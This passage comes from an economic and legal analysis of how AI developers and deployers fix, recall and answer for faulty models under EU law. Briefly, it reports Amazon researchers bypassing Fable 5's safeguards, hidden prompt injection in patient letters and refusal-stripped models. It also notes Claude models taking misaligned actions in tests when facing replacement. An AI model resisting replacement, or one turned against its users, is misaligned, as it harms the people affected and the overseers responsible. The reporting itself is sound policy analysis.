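Low adoption also weakens the developer's reason to make the fix. Suppose that the harm avoided and the cost of installation both rise in proportion to the share of holders who install it. The developer still spends 20 but avoids harm of only 40 times that share, so it makes the fix only if it expects more than half of holders to install it. If it expects 40% to do so, it would spend 20 to avoid harm of 16, so it does nothing. Yet the fix would be worth making if every holder installed it, because it would prevent harm of 40 at a total cost of 32, including installation.

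If the deployer's share of the harm rises from 20% to 40%, installing the fix saves it 40 and costs it 30, so it installs the fix without any payment. Any share above 30% is enough in this example. This could work even for holders the developer has never heard of, but only if they expect the harm to be traced to them.

The power to impose changes is less attractive when a change does more harm than good. Suppose the developer wants to move everyone to a version that saves it 20 in running costs but costs deployers a total of 60 in retesting and worse results. A deployer in control would refuse. If the developer is in control and has one large customer, the customer will pay between 20 and 60 to stop the change. This avoids the net loss of 40, but the developer has made money by threatening to cause it, which is hold-up. If 3,000 deployers instead share the cost equally, each loses only 0.02,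 which is too little to be worth negotiating over, so the change goes ahead.

A contract could let the developer impose only safety updates. The developer would then have a reason to describe a cheaper version as safer, and it might be right, since one update can both improve safety and cut costs. The deployer would struggle to tell how much of its loss from such an update came from the safety work. Even OpenAI could not say for certain which of the changes it had combined made GPT-4o sycophantic.

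### Cutting costs where the contract is silent

The same problem arises when a government pays a company to run a prison and the company cuts costs by hiring cheaper guards. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model a manager who can work on reducing costs or improving quality. Cutting costs lowers quality but doesn't breach the contract, because the contract is too vague.

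A company that owns the prison can cut costs without the government's approval. It keeps all the savings while the government bears the loss of quality, so it cuts costs too far. It also improves quality too little, because it has to negotiate payment for an improvement and receives only half of what the improvement is worth. If the government owns the prison, the manager needs approval for both kinds of change. The two sides then negotiate over the gain minus any lost quality. The manager receives at most half of that net gain, and so does too little cost cutting and too little quality improvement.

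A developer that runs its model behind an API is in much the same position as the prison company. It could compress the model or send easy requests to a smaller one, and the contract might say nothing about either. Let e be the work it puts into cutting costs, c(e) the saving and b(e) the loss of quality, with each unit of work costing 1. The best amount of work satisfies

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

A developer who controls the model ignores the loss and continues until c′(e) = 1. If the deployer controls the model and must approve the change, the developer receives half the net saving and stops when ½(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1. The table uses invented functions, c(e) = 8√e and b(e) = e.

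| | Work on cutting costs | Saving | Lost quality | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Developer controls | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Deployer controls | 1.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 7.1 |

When the developer has control, it makes a profit of 16 and the deployer loses 16. Deployer control comes close to the best result here because cutting costs does so much damage. Hart and colleagues find that the provider should have control when cost cuts barely affect quality. They find that the buyer should have control when cuts seriously damage quality and either improvements matter little or the provider would work almost as hard on them without control. A developer works less hard on improvements if the deployer could carry them out without the developer, because the developer's share of the gain then falls below half.

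Hart and colleagues assume that a cut never destroys more value than it saves. This excludes cases like the forced change above, which saved 20 and cost 60. The government in their model also acts for society as a whole, unlike a deployer. A deployer with control can cut costs at outsiders' expense too, for instance by skipping the safety update to save 30. Whichever company has control has a reason to spend less on anything the contract leaves out when someone else bears the loss.

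Competition can correct this if buyers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues think buyers can do so for most goods but probably not for health care, so competition may not be enough to discipline a company that summarises patients' letters. Competition could also have discouraged a fix in the sycophancy episode, because the users who tried the update liked it and a developer competing for their approval would have had a reason to keep it.

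### How long old versions stay in use

The evidence on how long deployers keep old models is mostly indirect. When OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o in January 2027, the model will be about 32 months old. The shutdown date limits how long customers can use these versions, but it doesn't show how many will keep using them until then. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, and existing fine-tuned models do not receive such updates.

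Open-weight models have no shutdown date. The many published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models do not change when Alibaba releases a better model. Whoever maintains a derivative has to decide whether to rebuild it on the new model, and some derivatives may have no maintainer.

Even if people switch to the fixed version at a steady rate, some will keep the old one for a long time. If 10% of the remaining holders switched each month (an invented rate), it would take seven months for more than half to switch, and 28% would still have the old version after a year. The risk could fall more slowly than the share of people with the old version, because those who want the dangerous ability have no reason to switch.

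### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

For ordinary software, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) deals with part of this problem by requiring manufacturers to supply security updates. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The manufacturer must handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years. It may fix only the newest version if existing users can get that version free and run it without paying for new hardware or software. A developer could therefore not rely on this exception if its new model needed twice the memory.

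Under the Act, products should normally be able to install security updates automatically, but users must be able to switch this off, so the manufacturer does not have final control over installation. The rule on automatic updates doesn't apply to components, or to professional networks where an unexpected update could disrupt operations. Manufacturers must also, where technically feasible, supply security updates separately from new features, so that users can get the fix without accepting the features. Separating the two is easy enough for a filter but harder for a retrained model, because the same training can change both its safety and its other behaviour.

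Whether these duties apply to an AI model depends on how the developer supplies it. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act generally excludes software that users only access remotely. The Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) likewise exclude standalone software services. Neither the guidance nor the FAQs are binding. On this reading, a model sold only through an API is outside the Act. But if a developer offers a phone app that depends on its own model, the Act also covers the service behind the app.

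A customer-run model is more likely to count, because the customer installs and operates it. A developer could still argue that a file of weights alone is not software, because the Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code" and weights are numbers. That argument is weaker if the file comes with the program that runs it. The Act has an article on high-risk AI systems, so it certainly covers some AI products. It excludes products that companies develop or modify exclusively for defence, which would leave out a European equivalent of Claude Gov.

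The Act largely exempts free open-source software that its maker does not monetise. To qualify, software must have public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Kimi K3 probably does not qualify because it restricts large hosts. Software can also lose the exemption if its maker uses it to earn money from other services, such as paid hosting. However, Orrick reports that a company offering free and paid versions of open-source software has only lighter duties for the free version.

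The law firm CMS considers a deployer to be the manufacturer if it builds a model into its own product and sells that product under its own name, whether it uses an API or an open-weight model. CMS also regards fine-tuning as a strong sign of a "substantial modification", and anyone who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's duties. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report the flaw to the component's maker and deal with it in its own product. A deployer could therefore have a legal duty to repair a fault in weights that it lacks the skill or access to change. A manufacturer may also be liable for damage caused by its failure to supply a security update.

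The Act's reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, giving an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

These duties may still not cover the hospital case. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A model that can break into other people's networks is dangerous, but it does not necessarily have such a weakness, and nor does a sycophantic model. If an attacker could hide instructions in a patient's letter that made the model use its tools against the hospital, the software company would have a vulnerability to fix. If its product counted as a medical device, however, separate EU rules would apply instead.

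## Withdrawing or recalling a model after release

If no fix is ready or works well enough, the developer or a government may want to take the model out of use. They may try to stop new supply, cut off people who already have access, disable installed copies or delete the weights. Withdrawal only stops new supply, while a recall takes the model away from existing users.

### What each form of release allows

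Cloud companies often stop offering a model for new use before they cut off existing users. When Microsoft marks a model in its cloud catalogue as deprecated, customers can't set up new deployments of it, but existing ones keep working. Once the model is retired, existing deployments return errors. DeciDiffusion's deprecation date was 16 April 2026 and its retirement date was 31 July, so existing customers had three and a half months to move. Microsoft didn't suggest a replacement.

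GitHub, Microsoft's software-sharing site, closed its model service in stages. The first stage, in June 2026, did not affect existing customers who were using the service. On 1 July, GitHub (2026) gave all customers 29 days' notice and scheduled short interruptions for 16 and 23 July to help them prepare. The closure also covered customers who brought their own key, so having a key doesn't help if the intermediary shuts its service.

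The table shows who can carry out each act.

| Act | API access | Managed fine-tuning | Customer-run model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new supply | Developer or cloud host | Developer or cloud host | Developer | Developer for the official copy; other holders can keep supplying theirs |
| Cut off existing access | Developer or cloud host | Developer or cloud host, which also stops the tuned version | Deployer, for its own users | Each hosting company, for its own customers |
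| Disable installed copies | Customers have none | Customers have none | Deployer, unless the copy needs a key that the developer can cancel | Each holder |
| Delete the weights | Developer, and any cloud host with a copy | Developer, and any cloud host with a copy | Deployer for its copy, developer for its own | Each holder; nobody for all copies |

A government can order a developer to use these powers, but the order can't give the developer powers it lacks. The American order that interrupted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. According to Fortune (2026), the order barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

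In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that all the other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but if it is correct, an attacker could have used another model while Fable's customers lost access.

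Anthropic could reverse the recall in stages because it had only cut off access and still had the weights. After the government gave its approval on 26 June, a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, a few days before Fable 5 returned.

A recall costs the developer sales and disrupts its customers, while much of the benefit may go to third parties. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recall costs the developer 30 and its customers 50, and prevents third-party harm of 100 if a suspected danger is real. The recall is worthwhile overall if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 80%. A developer that would bear 40% of the harm recalls the model once that chance exceeds 75%. The two thresholds are close only because the developer's disregard for its customers' loss roughly offsets its disregard for most of the harm.

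If the developer had to compensate its customers in full, the recall would cost it 80 and save it at most 40, so it would never recall the model. Compensating customers can therefore make outsiders less safe unless the developer also bears more of the harm. An authority that counted only the harm would make the opposite mistake and order a recall on the slightest suspicion.

### GPT-4o's two retirements

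Developers also retire models that they consider safe enough to keep. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers.

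On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time in 2025 to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It also said that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

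The 0.1% figure may understate how much subscribers valued GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say how many people the figure represented or whether the total included free users, who could not choose the model. If the total did include them, and a hypothetical 5% of users were paying subscribers, then 2% of subscribers chose GPT-4o on a given day.

OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after it removed GPT-4o, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Subscribers who had moved to GPT-5.1 therefore soon had to move again. Organisations get more time to adapt, because under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* they can turn on some older models for a limited period. GPT-4o also stayed available through the API, and OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown there for January 2027.

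A subscriber who has spent months learning how a model responds, or has built a custom assistant on it, has made a relationship-specific investment. GPT-4o's subscribers had no apparent contractual right that protected this investment. When their protest led OpenAI to bring the model back, the company described the decision as a response to feedback, not an obligation. Subscribers kept access for about six more months, until a date OpenAI chose.

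A flat subscription fee makes a developer less likely to keep a model that only a minority of subscribers want. In a hypothetical case, an old model costs $50,000 a month to run, and 2,000 subscribers would each pay up to $30 a month extra to keep it. Together they value it at $60,000 a month, more than it costs to run. But if everyone pays the same $20 a month and only 500 of them would cancel over the model's removal, the developer would lose $10,000 a month in subscriptions by removing it and save $50,000. A monthly surcharge of $25 to $30 would cover the cost of keeping the model if all 2,000 subscribers paid it.

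The users' protest does not show that the first removal was a mistake, because people may most want to keep a model for a trait that its developer has good reason to remove. The Decoder describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing, and OpenAI had reversed an update in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users too much.

### Promises about notice and old weights

A developer may give people who use its own product much less notice than it promises API customers. ChatGPT subscribers received 15 days' notice, while API customers should normally get at least six months.

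In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", as quoted by Haggstrom in *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic acknowledged that retiring a model has downsides even when a better one replaces it. One concern was safety, because some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

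Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The drawbacks of retirement listed in the update include the loss to users who value a particular model, limits on research, and possible risks to the models' welfare.

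Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models does not give anyone the right to use them. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, whereas a stored file needs no servers running to answer requests. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promise for going beyond anything other AI labs had done, but thought much remained to be done to preserve access. A hospital software company that depended on a retired model would gain nothing from the promise unless Anthropic agreed to run the model again. The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic exists, so if Anthropic failed, the promise could lapse just as customers lost their supplier.

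A promise to keep a model's weights can also conflict with safety. Someone could steal the stored weights, so if the model is dangerous enough, the developer might do better to break the promise and delete them. But deletion is the only one of the four acts that the developer cannot reverse, which is a reason to avoid it when the suspected danger may not be real.

### What happened when developers took down open weights

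A developer can achieve little by deleting the official copy of an open-weight model, as Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. Runway had created this version with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that the training data for it and similar models included child sexual abuse images. People were also using the model to make such images.

The model stayed on Hugging Face until the end of August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that it had been downloaded more than six million times in the previous month. The article followed questions to Runway and Hugging Face about why the model was still there. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. Runway had, and ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company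 called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

The model remained available on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. Another copy soon appeared on Hugging Face. In the 2025 forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who could not find Runway's page received a link to another Hugging Face page with the same content.

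Hugging Face could have removed the model without Runway's consent. Stability AI had once asked it to remove the model, claiming that Runway's release leaked Stability AI's intellectual property. In the discussion *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the ownership as disputed and reserved the right to disable the page, but Stability AI then withdrew its request. A host can therefore remove a model when the developer won't, but only from its own site.

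Deleting a model soon after release may not remove it from circulation. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere, 404 Media reported.

Microsoft had the same experience in 2025 with VibeVoice, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. It released the model on 25 August and announced on 5 September that it had removed the speech-generation code after finding that people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose (Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) gives both dates). The largest version is now missing from Microsoft's pages, but the collection *vibevoice-models* includes a copy dated 4 September. Microsoft's project page still links to the weights of a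 smaller version.

The licence can make such copying lawful. Microsoft (2026) released the image generator Mage-Flow on 22 July 2026, and the official copy has since disappeared from Hugging Face. *Mage-Flow*, an unmodified copy on the same site, is shared under the original MIT licence, which permits redistribution. A developer that chooses a permissive licence gives up the simplest legal objection to copies that remain after its own is gone.

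### Recall under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines recall broadly enough to include cutting off an online service. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, recall means any measure "aiming to achieve" an AI system's return to its provider, its removal from service, or the disabling of its use, once deployers have it. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop a system that is in the supply chain from reaching the market.

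Under the Act, a "deployer" is any organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The hospitals are therefore deployers, the software company is normally the provider of the summarising system, and the developer is the provider of the general-purpose model inside it. Recalling the system would take the product away from the hospitals, while recalling the model could affect every product built on it.

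Under *Article 20* of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to act without waiting for an order. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the provider learns that the system presents a risk, it must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

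According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, this duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. If the hospital summariser counted as a medical device, the later date would probably apply. If it were not high-risk, the software company would have no duty under Article 20.

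National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, but the European Commission alone enforces it for general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's supply, or withdraw or recall it. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

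Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider's model poses a systemic risk (broadly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models) and the provider offers to reduce it, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. In the hospital case, the developer might offer to block the hacking ability for all its API customers so that the Commission doesn't have to recall the model.

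The Commission can also examine the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Draft procedural rules would let it inspect the weights and the systems that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. This access would help the Commission judge whether a model is dangerous, but not find copies that other people hold.

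Article 93 is addressed to providers, so a request to the original developer of an open-weight model does not bind everyone who has downloaded it. The developer could delete its official copy, shut down its hosted service, warn the customers it knows and offer them a safer version. Article 3 defines recall by what a measure aims to achieve, which suggests that the developer could comply even if thousands of copies kept running. But that definition covers AI systems, and the Act has no separate definition for models.

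In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the introduction to the ban, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a provider should respond when people get round its safeguards by taking corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. Providers that keep effective control, for instance through a website, should follow reports of misuse more closely.

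This approach doesn't require developers to do the impossible, but it could reward them for giving up control, since they would then have less to do later. The regulation limits that reward by also requiring adequate safeguards at release. These must take into account that people might foreseeably bypass them without significant technical changes. Developers who release open weights therefore have to do most of the required work before release.

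### What hosts and cloud companies can do

Sites that share models can make a dangerous one harder to find, even after copies have spread. Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October 2026 the site removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose creator had stripped out its refusals and advertised it for "offensive cyber". The same creator still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored".

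Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left others. Its policy depends on what a model is designed for, and an uploader can usually change a model's description more easily than its weights. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into an "answering machine". A model without refusals has legitimate uses, but it can also help an attacker, however the uploader describes it.

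Taking a model down from one site can also lead users to upload copies to another. 404 Media reported that after Civitai deleted models used to generate likenesses of real people, users uploaded them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website let visitors find the copies by their old names or by a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Hosts could share hashes of banned files and block exact copies, whatever their names. But changing a single number in the weights would produce a different hash, so hosts would also need a way to recognise modified versions.

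Hosts can make a recall easier by controlling who downloads a model. Some models on Hugging Face are gated, meaning the owner sets conditions for access. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) describes how Microsoft brought this arrangement to its own cloud. If the owner or host keeps a record of who was given access, it can at least warn those people about a fault, though the record would not include anyone who got a copy from those people.

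Cloud companies have more influence over very large models, because few people own enough hardware to run one. They can stop offering a recalled model as a service and close the accounts of customers who break the companies' terms by running it. But to find a private copy on a rented machine, they might have to inspect customers' files or activity, which would worry a hospital that keeps patients' letters there. They can't stop people from running a model that is small enough for their own desktop computers.

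The value of these measures depends on who would misuse the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a takedown stops 90% of casual misuse but only 10% of misuse by determined attackers. If casual users would cause 60% of the harm, the takedown prevents 58% of the total. If they would cause only 20%, it prevents 26%. A takedown may therefore prevent much of the harm from fake intimate images, which many people make with ready-made tools, but much less of the harm from a skilled group planning to break into hospital networks.

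## Who pays when a deployed model causes harm

Taking a model out of use does not help people it has already harmed. Suppose criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient suffers lasting injury because staff cannot see her test results. She will probably never find the criminals, so she may seek compensation from the hospital, the software company or the model's developer. How much each expects to pay affects how much care it takes beforehand.

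### Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it

The usual economic rule is to hold liable the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes this rule from the economic analysis of accident law and warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that bears no loss under the law will do too little to reduce it.

An example with invented figures shows how hard it is to give everyone a reason to take care. A model has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100. The developer can halve the chance with a filter that costs 20. The deployer can also halve it by restricting the model's tools, which costs 10.

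| Who takes care | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Developer only | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Deployer only | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Both | 25 | 30 | 55 |

The best result is for the developer to build the filter and the deployer to restrict the tools. If the developer is liable for all the harm, the deployer has no reason to restrict the tools, and the total is 70. If the deployer is liable for all of it, the developer doesn't build the filter, and the total is 60. Once one side has acted, the other side's measure prevents a further 25 of harm. The developer would therefore have to bear at least 80% of the harm to spend 20 on the filter, and the deployer at least 40% to spend 10 on restricting the tools. Splitting the liability doesn't solve the problem, because these shares add up to 120%.

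A rule based on fault can do better. Suppose the deployer is liable for all the harm if it fails to restrict the tools, and for none if it restricts them. The deployer then spends 10 on restricting them to avoid an expected loss of at least 50. The developer bears the remaining harm, so it builds the filter, which costs 20 and saves 25. However, a court has to verify what the deployer did, which is easy for a list of connected tools but hard for the quality of a prompt. Liability law therefore has some of the same problems of proof as contracts.

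The hospital can also take precautions, such as keeping a copy of test results off the network. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that current rules often expose the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. A doctor who signs off on a faulty summary may be liable in this way.

### Firms that cannot pay

Liability has less effect on a firm with few assets. If a firm with assets of 50 has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, it expects to pay only 5, because it can't pay more than it has. Spending 20 to halve the risk would reduce the expected harm by 50 but save the firm only 2.5, so it doesn't spend the money. It would need assets of about 400 to break even on the spending.

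One remedy is to make a richer company cover the shortfall. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) cites work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier on products that people use to harm others. If users can pay in full and can see how safe the product is, making them solely liable gives the best result. If they can't pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer liable for the rest. Under that rule, if a start-up deployer with assets of 50 caused harm of 1,000, it would pay the first 50 and the developer would pay the other 950.

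Compulsory insurance is another remedy. An insurer that had to cover the whole harm would charge the start-up a premium of about 100, or about 50 if the start-up halved the risk. The start-up would spend 20 on halving the risk to save 50 on its premium, if the insurer could check that it had done the work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if insurers are very good at reducing a kind of harm, this is a reason to make AI developers more liable for it.

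Insurance on these terms could put the start-up out of business, since even the lower premium equals all its assets. That would be a good result if the product caused more harm than it was worth to customers, but it would also favour large companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that once firms have to pay for the harm their AI causes, success will depend partly on having enough capital to absorb the cost. According to the paper, even a rich deployer may check its AI too little, because it bears the whole cost of checking while the resulting tools and knowledge also help other deployers.

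### Whether the developer or the operator should be liable

De Chiara and colleagues use a formal model to compare two rules for harm caused by an AI system's false answers. Under one, the developer is liable. Under the other, liability falls on the operator, the person who acts on the answer, such as a doctor who relies on a summary. Events happen in four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy, which the operator cannot observe, and sets a price.
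2. The operator decides whether to buy the system, which then recommends a risky or a safe course of action. A reliable system is always right, while an unreliable one does no better than a coin toss.
3. The operator may pay to check the recommendation, which sometimes reveals that the system is unreliable.
4. The operator acts. The risky course brings a benefit, but it may injure outsiders and damage the operator's reputation.

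If the operator is liable for the harm, it makes the right decisions about checking the model's recommendations and acting on them. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because operators can't see the improvement and won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it spends money on accuracy, but the operator may follow a favourable recommendation without checking it.

The table applies the model to De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative values. The risky course is worth 4 to the operator and has a 30% chance of causing a harm of 20, which would also bring the operator a reputational loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and exposes an unreliable system 80% of the time. The joint gain is the two parties' combined gain after compensating outsiders in full.

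| Chance that the system is reliable, before the developer spends anything | Joint gain if the operator is liable | Chance that it is reliable after a liable developer has improved it | Joint gain if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 48% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 63% | 0.99 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 89% | 2.19 |

With these values, developer liability becomes the better rule once the initial chance passes about 65%. When the system is weak, careful checking by the operator matters more than a small improvement to the system, but checking adds less when the system is already good, and further improvement then matters more. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology advances.

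One compromise is to make the operator liable unless it has checked the answer. This resembles the fault rule in the earlier example, and it can lead to too much checking, since some operators will check only to pass the liability to the developer. The rule also requires proof that the check took place.

The result depends on operators being unable to see the developer's spending. If they could see how accurate the system was, they would pay for accuracy, and operator liability would give the best outcome in every case. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that customers can see this spending. In that model, a developer sells access to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents and negotiate their fees after the developer has invested in safety. Making the developer liable changes little, because it can pass the cost on through its fees. It may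 still invest too little, since it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, though a strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

For AI models, it is more realistic to assume that safety spending is hidden, because customers can run their own tests but can't see most of the developer's safety work, and rare failures are hard to measure. Neither paper's model covers catastrophes well. Tsoy explicitly leaves them out, and De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable can pay.

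Liability can also change who benefits from AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) considers doctors who are liable for using AI on disadvantaged patients, for whom it is less accurate. A moderate increase in liability makes doctors use AI less for these patients, even where it would help them. A larger increase can lead the developer to make the system more accurate for these patients, and doctors then use it more for them.

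### How contracts move the loss

Companies can move losses between themselves by contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, a cap limits what one party can owe, and an exclusion removes liability for a kind of loss. OpenAI's business terms contain all three.

A cap on liability affects a rich developer much as a lack of assets affects a poor one. Suppose the software company pays the developer $20,000 a month, and there is a 10% chance that a fault in the model will cost the company $3 million in claims from patients. With a cap of twelve months' payments, as in OpenAI's terms, the developer owes at most $240,000, so it expects to pay the company $24,000 instead of $300,000. This gives it much less reason to prevent the fault, even if it could pay the full $3 million.

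An indemnity can have the opposite effect. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages customers to adopt the product and can also commit Microsoft to avoiding infringement. Customers who can't see how carefully a developer chose its training data still know that it will pay if it chose badly. Developers have been less willing to make such promises about physical injury, which depends more on how the deployer uses the model.

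Some companies leave the loss with the customer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes clients bear any losses its AI agent causes them. A client can at least read this term and decide not to use the agent. But an injured patient never agreed to the contract between the developer and the software company, so it can't take away her right to sue either of them.

She still needs a legal basis for her claim, and the contract may affect whether she is paid. If she sues the software company and the cap stops it from recovering the money from the developer, the company may go bankrupt before paying her in full.

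### The EU's new product liability rules

In Europe, a patient may soon be able to claim compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable even if they were careful. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

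The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction to the Directive changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new, so a large enough update could bring an older AI system under the new rules.

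Under the Directive, software now counts as a product, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over a network. This is broader than the Cyber Resilience Act, which generally excludes software that people only access remotely. A developer might argue that a file of weights is only information, which is not a product, but that would be hard to maintain for a model running inside a working service.

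The software company would be the manufacturer of its summarising product. The developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, because a digital service counts as a component under the Directive if the product can't perform one of its functions without that service. If both were liable, the patient could claim the full amount from either company, and the one that paid could try to recover some of it from the other. If the developer were outside the EU, she could also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

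The companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, and a member state can't cap it, but the companies can divide the cost between themselves. The Directive expressly lets a small software maker and the company that builds its software into a product agree that the company won't recover the money from the software maker. It leaves most other questions about recovery to national law, so a court might have to decide whether a large developer's contractual cap on recovery applies.

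Only people can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. If an attack shut down the hospital, the injured patient could claim, but the hospital couldn't recover its costs under these rules. A patient whose letters the attackers published would have to rely on data protection law.

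Showing that the model was defective would be harder. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A summary that left out a patient's allergy would probably meet this test. A model that helped criminals break into a network might not, because it did what its user asked. If a court did find the model defective, the criminals' part in the harm would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The preamble to the Directive says that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This would matter most where the model itself began the attack.

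The Directive makes some of these facts easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can still rebut the presumption, but it then has to produce the records. These rules reduce the verifiability problem for the injured person, but not for two companies disputing their contract.

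### Control after sale

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The new Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or substantial modifications that are still within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The Directive doesn't require anyone to supply an update, but a manufacturer that could have supplied one may have to pay for the resulting harm.

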